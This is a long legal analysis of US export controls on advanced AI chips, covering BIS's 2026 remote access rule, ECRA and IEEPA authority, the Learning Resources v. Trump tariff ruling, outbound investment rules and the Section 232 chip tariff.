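The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collects comments. BIS's press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because Chinese-headquartered companies already needed licensed suppliers to obtain the chips physically.

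Its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a listed AI chip, or a server containing one, needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. This applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

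Aggregate TPP is the sum of the performance scores of the chips in question. An H200 scores 15,832, so 757 of them come to 11,984,824 and 758 to 12,000,656. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other processors:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

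A threshold of 758 H200s is low for an AI data centre. The chips would fit in 95 eight-chip servers and would themselves draw only about half a megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a customer could have bought 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. Aggregate TPP also measures the chips' combined speed, not how long they are used. An operator that gives a Chinese company access to 758 H200s for a week therefore seems to cross the same line as one that does so for three years, although the second customer can do far more computing.

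Section 744.24 is also limited to chips in 3A090 and its related entries, whose technical thresholds BIS left unchanged. Nvidia's H20 falls outside those thresholds, so a data centre can apparently rent out any number of H20s to Chinese companies unless BIS sends it, or its supplier, a letter requiring a licence. The new section lets BIS send such letters.

BIS counts computing power across "linked data centers" as well as within one building. Linked data centers are sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and a digital connection is enough to link them. Without this provision, an operator could put 700 H200s for a Chinese customer in each of three cities and stay below the threshold at each one. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest.

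To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether people or companies in a D:5 country own or control any customer. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use until the supplier resolves the doubt. Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that it will need one if it later serves covered companies above the threshold, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

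There is an exclusion for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify, and a company that relies on the exclusion must report the arrangement to BIS. BIS says that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion covers a large and ordinary use of AI chips by Chinese internet companies, but only the customer can easily tell whether a system qualifies, since the operator can see which chips are busy but may not see what they are computing.

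A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send listed AI chips, whatever their intended use, to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the products, quantities and parties. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight notes that the rule also requires a licence for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

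### A Malaysian data centre under the rule

Suppose a Malaysian company with no foreign parent builds a data centre in Johor and orders 2,000 H200s from a server maker. The chips have a combined TPP of 31,664,000, but the threshold for applying section 744.24 counts only the computing power available to or for covered companies.

The server maker first needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia. BIS will consider the effect on US national security, how well Malaysia controls exports and how closely it works with BIS on enforcement. If the operator belonged to a company in Seattle, the server maker could ship without that licence and file monthly reports instead, but section 744.24 would still apply because it has no exception for American operators.

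The Malaysian company plans to rent 500 chips to a game developer based in Shenzhen. Those chips total 7,916,000 TPP, well below the threshold. The company then agrees to rent another 300 chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. The subsidiary counts because its ultimate parent is in China, which brings the combined total for the two customers to 12,665,600 TPP. Moving the 300 chips to a second site in Thailand would not lower that total if the operator ran both sites as one system.

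Replacing the Beijing company's subsidiary with an independent Singaporean firm that trained a model on the company's behalf would not help either. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" covered companies, directly or indirectly, and Jones Day reads it as requiring a licence where a customer uses the access to train or supply models for them. The server maker therefore has to find out who its customer's customers are and, in some cases, who those customers work for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts for computing capacity may not give operators the right to ask for this information.

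The Shenzhen developer might use its 500 chips only to recommend games to players. WilmerHale says the exclusion applies when the data centre provides computing power only for such a system, so the operator could not safely leave those chips out of the total if it also rented others to a Chinese chatbot company.

In a second version, the operator receives its chips in January 2027, under a licence or from a supplier that did not need one, and rents them to Malaysian banks. In June it signs the two Chinese customers. No one ships anything, and the banks give up some capacity on the machines. Under section 744.24 the operator now needs a licence, even if it had nothing to do with importing the chips. BIS can reasonably say that an ordinary export control governs the server maker's shipment in the first version, but it needs a further legal argument to cover the June rentals.

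### The government's argument and its weak points

The difference between the two versions is easy to miss because both lead to the same form and the same reviewing officials. In the first, BIS blocks the shipment of a chip to a destination where it expects an unwelcome use. The legal case for this part of section 744.24 is strong. Export law has long worked this way. For example, a supplier that knows its customer will use an ordinary pump in a chemical weapons plant needs a licence for the pump. ECRA requires Commerce to keep a list of end uses that threaten national security, and does not limit that list to weapons. Even if renting out computing power is purely a service, shipping the chip that makes it possible is an export, and BIS never said otherwise in its advisory opinions.

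In the second version BIS reaches a company that already holds the chip lawfully. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes the same division, between controls on exporting the physical chips and restrictions on using them once they are abroad. For the restrictions on use, the government's argument runs as follows:

1. The chip is an item subject to US jurisdiction, whoever owns it and wherever it is.
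2. A change in an item's end use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer.
3. Beginning to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies is a change in the chip's end use.
4. Commerce can require a licence for an in-country transfer, including one by a foreign company, so the operator needs a licence.

Opponents have little to gain from attacking the first premise, because doubts about the foreign direct product rule are weakest for listed AI chips, and a chip that was never subject to US jurisdiction would fall outside section 744.24 anyway.

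The second premise comes almost directly from ECRA. WilmerHale reports that BIS openly relies on it, stating that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" counts as a transfer. The difficulty is how broadly to read "end-use". The five-country requirement applies to transfers within Malaysia as well as shipments to it. If every new use of a chip were a change of end use, a Malaysian hospital that switched its H200s from reading scans to scheduling appointments would need American permission. BIS surely does not intend that, so it needs to explain which changes count.

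Most of the dispute therefore concerns the third premise. An operator can argue that the end use of its chips has always been selling computing power, and that a new customer does not change this. It can also argue that it remains the end user. The EAR describe an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, and a company that logs in from Shenzhen uses the chip without receiving it. BIS itself reasoned in 2009 that the customer of a computing service receives no commodity. On this view, BIS has relabelled a service as a transfer. WilmerHale makes this objection, writing that BIS appears to claim power over remote access services provided by non-US persons.

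The government can answer with the example of a machine shop. Suppose a foreign shop imports an American lathe to make bicycle parts and later uses it to make missile parts for a customer. Few export lawyers would doubt that the lathe's end use has changed, even though the shop still owns it and the customer receives only parts. ECRA also refers to a change in end use *or* end user, so the use must be able to change while the user stays the same. It is natural to judge whether the use has changed by looking at what the item produces and for whom.

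The lathe comparison fits some rentals better than others. Missile parts are dangerous whoever orders them, but section 744.24 covers a Chinese company's harmless translation service as well as its military work. An opponent can argue that this controls customers rather than uses. BIS's best reply is that the rule sets a threshold at the computing power it considers enough to train or run advanced models, and excludes recommender systems because of what they do. Those choices make the provision look more like a rule about use, although 758 H200s is a modest number for companies that train the largest models, and the threshold does not separate training from everyday work.

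Opponents can also point to the structure of the statute. One paragraph of 50 U.S.C. § 4812 covers transfers of items, and a second covers activities, but only those of US persons and only on certain subjects. If BIS can control any service that a foreigner performs with an American item, it has more freedom over foreign companies' services than over those of Americans who use no such items, which would be an odd result for Congress to want. The government can respond that the second paragraph still has a purpose if the first is broad, because it applies even when the American uses no US item.

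The fourth premise is stronger than the phrase "non-US persons" suggests, because ECRA expressly covers transfers by foreign persons. A Malaysian operator's nationality therefore helps it only if the rental is not a transfer. The argument again depends on the third premise.

The text alone does not settle that premise, and BIS's own history weakens its position. For years it told companies that computing services were outside the EAR. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expressly given it power over remote access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed such a law. But agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have. The better reading is probably that BIS can treat a large and deliberate shift of capacity to covered customers as a change of end use, but cannot treat every rental that way. BIS's argument gets stronger the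 more a case resembles that of an operator that imported chips for one declared purpose and then used them for another.

BIS has not claimed a general power over remote access, and whether section 744.24 applies depends partly on where the chips are. National Law Review observes that a Chinese company can still rent H200s in Virginia without coming under the section, because nobody exported those chips and an in-country transfer has to happen in a foreign country. This gap makes little sense if the aim is to keep computing power from Chinese companies, but it follows from using a statute about the movement and use of exported goods.

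### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

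The omission is a serious problem for the argument about transfers. If the Johor operator has rented the same 800 chips to the same two Chinese companies since 2025, neither the end use nor the end user changed on 19 November, so by the government's own definition no transfer took place that day. BIS's threat is also unusual. BIS threatens to restrict the operator's future imports, not to penalise it for breaking the law, which may mean the agency doubts that continuing an existing rental is a violation. The threat can work even if BIS would lose the legal argument, because a data centre that cannot buy new chips will soon lose customers to one that can. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days.

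BIS now also says that the 2023 requirement for chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies already covered exports to a data centre if such a company was its exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it took more than half of the computing power. BIS told companies that had made such exports that they should disclose their violations. National Law Review calls this reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

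A data centre can pass one test and fail the other. If a small site rents all of its 100 H200s to one Beijing company, that company uses only 1,583,200 TPP, far below the threshold in section 744.24. The site still fails the older test, because the company takes all of its capacity. The Johor data centre passes the older test, since its Chinese customers rent 800 of its 2,000 chips, but it needs a licence under the new one.

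The claim about primary users is the easier of the two claims about the past to defend. If a supplier sends a machine to a Malaysian company that exists only to run it for a customer in Beijing, the machine can fairly be called "for" that customer, and the word "for" has to cover more than shipments addressed to the Chinese company itself. But a company in that position could have read the 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, and concluded in good faith that the remote customer was buying a service. It would have a reasonable complaint if BIS punished it under a 50 percent line that the agency announced in November 2026.

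### The power over US persons

ECRA's other route, 50 U.S.C. § 4812(a)(2), is a power over activities, so it can be used without deciding whether a service is a transfer. It lets the president control what US persons do anywhere in the world in relation to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. A US person is, broadly, an American citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States. The EAR prohibit US persons from giving unlicensed "support" to these activities, and support includes performing a contract or service that the person knows will help.

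BIS made its most ambitious use of this power in October 2022. Alongside controls on chips and chipmaking tools, it required licences for US persons who helped develop or produce advanced chips at factories in China, including by servicing equipment that was not subject to the EAR. Section 4812(a)(2) does not list making processors, so BIS tied the work to the list by telling US persons that it carried an unacceptable risk of contributing to weapons or military-intelligence uses. American equipment companies withdrew engineers from Chinese factories within days, and Dutch and Japanese suppliers had to consider which of their employees held American passports. In 2023 BIS exempted people working for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, because other rules already governed much of that work.

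In May 2025 the agency applied similar reasoning to AI training. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises its policy statement, which treated supplying advanced computing items or services to a cloud provider that trains AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. A foreign company that trained models capable of supporting such uses risked being added to the Entity List, and US persons might need a licence to support that training. BIS relied on what the model might be used for and on who was helping, and did not claim that training a model for a Chinese company was an export.

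This power does not cover most of the Johor data centre's business. The operator is a Malaysian company, so it is not a US person, and recommending video games is not a military activity. An American engineer on its staff would need to be careful if a customer turned out to be working for the Chinese military. An American cloud company would have to take the same care with a customer in Virginia, where section 744.24 does not apply. In 2024 Commerce proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but it relied on emergency powers.

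The link between the activity and the danger is the weak part of this route. In 2022 BIS argued in effect that advanced chips are useful for so many weapons that helping certain factories make such chips was too risky. The same reasoning would cover almost any large AI model, so the statutory list would hardly limit the power. A licence requirement for knowingly training a model for a military intelligence service is well within the statute. A requirement covering all AI work on behalf of Chinese companies would be much harder to justify, and section 744.24 let BIS avoid defending one.

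### Access to an AI model

In June 2026 a US directive restricted foreign nationals' access to two models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, and the dispute over it went to court. A model's user is even further from the hardware than a company that rents processors, because the user just types a question and gets back text from a model running on somebody else's chips. The argument against treating this as an export depended on the meaning of the word "release".

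A deemed export requires someone to disclose technology or source code to a foreign person. With a hosted AI model, the obvious candidate is the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. A foreign national who uses the model does not receive the weights and cannot read them in its answers. This closely resembles the hosted software in BIS's earlier opinions, which found no export as long as the user could not download the program and received no controlled technology. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control entry for certain model weights, but the entry covered the weights themselves, and BIS removed it in November 2026.

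A narrower claim, that a model's answer can itself contain technology, is more plausible. If a foreign national asked how to carry out a controlled step in chip manufacturing and the model gave unpublished details, the answer might release that technology just as an engineer's email would. However, much of what models produce is ordinary conversation or published information, which the EAR generally do not restrict. This reasoning could support rules on particular subjects or safeguards against particular answers, but it would not easily support barring foreign nationals from a whole model.

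The government also cannot simply reuse its argument for rented chips, which requires an exported item whose end use changes in a foreign country. A model that runs on servers in the United States has not been exported. If Anthropic placed the weights in a data centre abroad, the government would have an item there and could try to describe a new group of users as a change of end use, but it would face the same difficulties as with the Johor rentals. To cover a foreign national's use of a model hosted in the United States, the government has to identify technology that the person actually receives, find a listed military or weapons activity that a US person is supporting, or look beyond export control law.

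## Emergency powers and other economic security laws

When an act is hard to describe as an export, the main alternative to ECRA is IEEPA, a 1977 emergency statute. It covers almost any dealing with a foreign party, including services, so officials can use it without identifying a shipment or a release of technology. But the president has to declare an emergency first, and Congress has exempted some subjects from the statute.

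### What IEEPA requires and excludes

To use IEEPA, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The president may then use the powers only against that threat. An emergency over foreign cyberattacks, for instance, does not authorise rules about steel.

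IEEPA grants its powers in one long sentence, which combines nine verbs, such as "regulate" and "prohibit", with eleven kinds of dealing, such as use, transfer and exportation. In a concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan counted 99 permitted actions from these combinations. Each action must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". Selling an H200 to a company in Shanghai easily meets this condition. The Treasury, which runs most IEEPA programmes, counts contracts and services as property. Either the person acting or the property must also be subject to US jurisdiction.

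Declaring the emergency has rarely been an obstacle. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, counted 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under the statute by January 2024, 39 of which were still in effect. The oldest dates from 1979, when Iran took US embassy staff hostage. The president must renew each emergency every year, which some experts regard as a formality. Congress can end an emergency only by joint resolution, which the president can veto, and before 2023 it had never tried to end one declared under IEEPA.

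IEEPA does not let the president restrict ordinary travel, personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or, in most circumstances, humanitarian donations. The broadest exclusion, known as the Berman Amendment, bars the president from directly or indirectly regulating "information or informational materials" in any format, such as publications, films and news feeds. Congress added it in 1988 and widened it in 1994.

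In 2020 this exclusion defeated the first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. President Trump ordered Commerce to prohibit transactions with the app's Chinese owner, and Commerce drafted rules against providing hosting and other technical services to TikTok. The government argued that the rules regulated business services, not the videos. Two federal judges blocked the rules, reasoning that cutting off the services would indirectly regulate the information users exchanged. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021, and in 2024 Congress passed a separate statute to force a sale.

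The Berman Amendment's exclusion for information does not protect chip sales, because a processor is not information. It could protect some uses of chips. The Treasury reads the exclusion as covering only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, which would leave out an AI model that a customer pays someone to train. The courts in the TikTok cases did not have to decide how far that reading holds for computing services.

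### Running export controls without an export statute

The strongest evidence that IEEPA can support chip controls is that it once supported all controls on civilian exports. The 1979 export statute had an expiry date, and Congress repeatedly failed to renew it in time. Each time, the president declared an emergency and ordered Commerce to keep enforcing the same regulations under IEEPA. Casey and Wilhelm (2022) date these emergencies to 1983, 1984, 1990, 1994 (twice) and 2001. The 2001 emergency kept the EAR in force for almost 17 years, until Congress passed ECRA in August 2018.

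These declarations described the threat as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology once the statute had expired. A critic could object that the cause was Congress's failure to act, which is neither foreign nor extraordinary. The government answered that the danger came from foreign buyers and that the expiry only exposed the country to it.

Courts accepted the use of emergency powers to continue export controls after the export control statute expired. President Ford had used them this way during an earlier lapse, in 1976 and 1977, under the Trading with the Enemy Act, IEEPA's predecessor. Spawr Optical Research, a California company, sent laser mirrors to the Soviet Union during that lapse and argued that no valid regulation prohibited it. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions, partly because Congress had known how presidents were filling the gaps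 and had not objected. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit appeals court let Commerce continue to withhold licensing records under the expired statute's confidentiality rule.

In 2010, the D.C. Circuit dismissed a case brought by Micei International, a Macedonian company that had asked it to review a penalty directly, as the 1979 act had allowed. The court held that a president can keep regulations in force by executive order but cannot give a court jurisdiction. Commerce's agents also lost some of their police powers when the act expired and had to rely on the Marshals Service to deputise them.

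IEEPA was still a serious basis for enforcement against foreign companies. In 2017 the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate it by sending American equipment to Iran.

ECRA ended the need for this arrangement, but BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, from January 2025, still cited IEEPA and the 2001 emergency order alongside ECRA as authority for the part of the regulations that contains the foreign direct product rule. BIS could fall back on these authorities if a court decides that a chip control goes beyond ECRA, but the lapse precedent only partly supports this. Presidents who used IEEPA during the lapses between 1983 and 2018 were continuing a system that Congress had designed and evidently wanted to keep. A president who used it to get around one of ECRA's limits would be acting against Congress's most recent decision on the subject.

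### Learning Resources v. Trump

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not allow the president to impose any tariffs. It was the Court's first decision on the question. Small businesses and 12 states had sued after President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits in 2025 and imposed tariffs on most imports. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point.

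The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in the statute. It argued that a tariff is a way of regulating imports, and a milder one than a ban, which the statute plainly allows. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it.

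Roberts also pointed out that the same sentence covers exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, IEEPA would let the president tax exports, which the Constitution forbids. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years. The government cited President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge, which a lower court had upheld under the predecessor statute, but the majority thought a single, limited ruling could not have settled the meaning of the phrase.

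The six justices disagreed about how to interpret the statute. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim an extraordinary power of great economic or political importance. The government asked for exceptions for emergencies and foreign affairs, but Roberts rejected both for tariffs. Kagan, joined by Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, considered the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary statutory interpretation gave the same answer. Jackson added that committee reports showed Congress had intended IEEPA to be used for freezing and controlling foreign property.

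Gorsuch and Barrett both applied the major questions doctrine but disagreed about what it is. Gorsuch treated it as a rule that protects Congress's powers by requiring clear language. Barrett regarded it as part of finding the most natural meaning of a text, and warned that a stricter version would have judges making policy. Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He read "regulate" broadly and thought the doctrine should not restrict the president in foreign affairs.

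For chips, the ruling's most direct consequence is that a president cannot use IEEPA to charge for an export licence, since the charge would raise revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that the ruling does not affect the 25 percent chip tariff, because the president imposed it under Section 232, which the Court distinguished from IEEPA as a law that authorises duties.

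A ban on chip exports, or a licence requirement without a fee, has a much stronger legal basis. IEEPA contains the words "prohibit" and "exportation", and it expressly allows the president to act through licences. Kagan wrote that quotas and quarantines fit the phrase "regulate importation" because they restrict trade without raising money. A cap on the number of H200s an exporter may sell to China is the same kind of measure. Past practice counted against the tariffs but supports export controls, because every president from Ronald Reagan to Donald Trump used IEEPA to run them.

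An opponent could still invoke the major questions doctrine against a very broad chip order, such as a worldwide ban. But only three justices applied the doctrine in *Learning Resources*, and Roberts left open how it works for foreign affairs powers other than tariffs. Kagan's group rejects the doctrine, and the dissenters would not apply it to foreign affairs, so it is hard to find five votes for using it against an export ban. The government might lose anyway. Kagan's method includes asking whether Congress would plausibly have granted the power in question, and the majority expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The majority also did not decide whether trade deficits are the kind of threat that justifies an emergency.

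### Supply chains, cloud customers and investment

Presidents have used IEEPA for several measures that affect the AI chip trade where export law does not easily apply. Each measure depends on a particular declared emergency, which limits how officials can use it.

Executive Order 13873, issued in May 2019, covers technology coming into the United States. It lets Commerce prohibit transactions in information and communications technology supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", where the technology poses an undue risk. Commerce has used it against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky and, in January 2025, against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, with the software restrictions applying from model year 2027. For AI chips, the order would suit a case where an American data centre wanted to install Huawei's processors.

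The order does not suit exports of Nvidia chips, because the supplier is American and the risk arises abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 directive about Anthropic's models, considers the order as a possible basis for restricting foreign users and finds it a poor fit because its drafters aimed it at imports. The order was still available for such arguments in the summer of 2026, and its most important current use is Commerce's car rule.

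President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 in January 2021, on his last full day in office, under an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity. Hackers had been renting American servers under false names, which made them hard to trace. The order required the Commerce Department to write rules making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. It also called for a power to prohibit or restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or from particular countries, heavily involved in malicious cyber activity.

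Commerce published its proposal in January 2024. Cloud companies would have to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment and internet address, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Under President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, they would also have to report to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

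The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and Trump revoked the 2023 AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the AI reporting requirement but not for customer identification, which depends on an earlier Trump order. No final rule appears to have followed. In November 2026 the government instead issued the remote access rule under ECRA, which does not cover chips rented in the United States.

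The proposal would have applied to those rentals, because IEEPA covers services that American providers sell to foreign customers. Its weakness is that the declared emergency concerns cyberattacks. Commerce could use it to find out who is renting and to stop hackers, but would have trouble using it to keep ordinary Chinese AI companies out of American data centres. For that, the president would probably need to declare an emergency about Chinese AI development.

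An American fund that buys shares in a Shanghai chip designer exports no item, so the Export Control Reform Act does little to restrict the investment. President Biden addressed such investments in August 2023 with Executive Order 14105, which declared an emergency over countries that develop sensitive technology for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. The order followed several failed attempts at legislation, according to Blank Rome's *The COINS Act*. The Treasury's rules under the order took effect on 2 January 2025. They bar US persons from some investments in China-linked companies and require them to report others. The rules cover semiconductors, AI systems and quantum technology, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains. For chip design, the Treasury borrowed the 3A090.a export control thresholds, so an American fund may not invest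 in a Chinese company that designs processors as powerful as the H100.

Congress then gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes a bipartisan consensus that such limits should not depend on executive action alone. The existing rules stay in force for now. According to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026), the programme now has express statutory authorisation, and the Treasury has until March 2027 to issue revised rules. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026) likewise treats the act as a revision of the Treasury's regulations rather than a new system.

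The act also requires the Treasury to set up a confidential process for investors to ask whether a deal is prohibited. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the act lets the president use IEEPA powers to sanction certain China-connected persons with significant operations in the Chinese defence or surveillance technology sectors. Opponents of the investment rules now gain little by arguing that the 2023 emergency was not real.

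### Whether IEEPA could replace ECRA for rented chips

The remote access rule is legally difficult for BIS because the agency has to describe a rental as an in-country transfer. IEEPA might avoid this problem. If the president declared an emergency over Chinese AI development and prohibited anyone subject to US jurisdiction from providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, the order could rest on the words "use" and "transactions" in IEEPA. The government would not have to argue that the chip's end use had changed. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia are a precedent, since they already cover some cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review points out.

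BIS's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 would do little to weaken such an order. The EAR depended on IEEPA when BIS issued them, but they explained what the regulations covered at the time and did not address whether the president could use IEEPA to regulate computing services.

The case is fairly simple for an American cloud company. The company is a US person, its Chinese customer is a foreign national with a contract, and the order would apply equally to its data centres in Virginia and Malaysia. This would be hard to achieve under ECRA.

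The Malaysian operator in Johor is a harder case because it has no American parent. It is not a US person, so the government would have to argue that its chips are property subject to US jurisdiction. Sanctions lawyers usually use that phrase for property that is in the United States or in an American's possession, and the Johor chips are neither. The government could reply that for decades it enforced reexport controls under IEEPA against foreign companies holding American goods. ZTE's guilty plea supports this, but ZTE had shipped equipment to a sanctioned country, while the Johor operator would only have let a customer log in. If the argument failed, the Treasury could still threaten to put the operator on a sanctions list, which would cut it off from American suppliers and banks.

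The Berman Amendment is the largest legal risk to an IEEPA order. ECRA has a related limit, in 50 U.S.C. § 4813(b), which bars Commerce from controlling exports of items that IEEPA's exclusions protect, subject to an exception for certain security purposes. That limit does little to help the operator under the remote access rule, because the rule controls chips, which are not information. An IEEPA order would regulate the rental itself. A data centre's customer sends in data and receives results, and both could count as information. The government would argue that it was restricting the supply of computing power, whatever the customer computed. It made a similar argument about TikTok's technical services and lost. It would have a better chance here, because TikTok's users were exchanging finished videos, while a company renting 758 H200s is mostly buying calculations that nobody has yet performed.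 The government's argument would be much weaker if the customer rented access to a finished AI model, which answers questions in text. Harvard Law Review considers IEEPA an even weaker basis than the EAR for the Anthropic directive, partly because it treats the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, though section 4813(b) narrows that difference. One company suing over the directive has already raised the informational materials argument.

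Kagan objected that reading tariffs into IEEPA would let presidents ignore the limits in every other tariff law. Opponents could also make this argument about the limits in ECRA, especially since Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act. But failure to pass a bill is weak evidence of what an older statute means. Congress also left IEEPA in place when it enacted ECRA, after 35 years in which presidents had used IEEPA for export controls. The comparison with tariffs is imperfect because IEEPA had no similar history of use alongside the tariff laws.

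Replacing ECRA with IEEPA would also have practical drawbacks. The president would have to renew the emergency every year, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of BIS's "is informed" letter, which is the form the June 2026 directive to Anthropic took. IEEPA does not provide the control list, the performance thresholds or the staff who license chips. During the lapse, presidents could rely on the EAR for all of these, and an IEEPA order on rented chips would probably have to do the same, even for the definition of TPP.

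## Whether permission to sell chips can carry a price

After *Learning Resources*, a president cannot use IEEPA to charge for an export licence. When the Court ruled, the government already had another way to collect money on chip sales to China. It had asked Nvidia and AMD for a share of their revenue in August 2025, and five weeks before the ruling it imposed a Section 232 tariff on the chips it was about to allow into China.

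### From a revenue share to a tariff

Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration reversed its April restriction on Nvidia's H20 in late July 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Under a deal that emerged in August, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. Later that month, Nvidia told investors on its *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that officials expected 15 percent or more but had not published a rule requiring it. Nvidia made about $60 million from H20s under the August licences, so the government's share would have been about $9 million.

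On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent. According to a White House official cited in Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, the chips would go from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and the government would collect its share there as an import tax.

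Trump imposed the tariff through Proclamation 11,002, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which he signed on 14 January 2026. The tariff took effect the next day, as did BIS's rule making H200 licences easier to get. The BIS rule contains nothing about a payment, and the proclamation contains nothing about China or export licences.

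The tariff applies to two narrow bands of performance:

- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls here.
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. AMD's MI325X falls here.

Nvidia's H100 falls outside both bands because its memory is too slow, so importers owe nothing on it, even though it is within the limits for BIS's easier review. Importers of chips inside the bands also owe nothing if the chips are for US data centres, research, repairs, start-ups, consumer products, industry or the public sector. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, as a result, importers paid little or no tariff on the $143.2 billion of processing units that entered the country in the first half of 2026.

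Sales to China started slowly. The US government granted a licence for small amounts of H200s in February, but the Chinese government restricted purchases. In its report for the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) put its H200 shipments at less than 1 percent of data centre revenue, or under $890 million. The company had not managed to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

In the following quarter Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. It then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). Nvidia did not disclose how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200. If all of it did, and customs officers valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff would have been $600 million.

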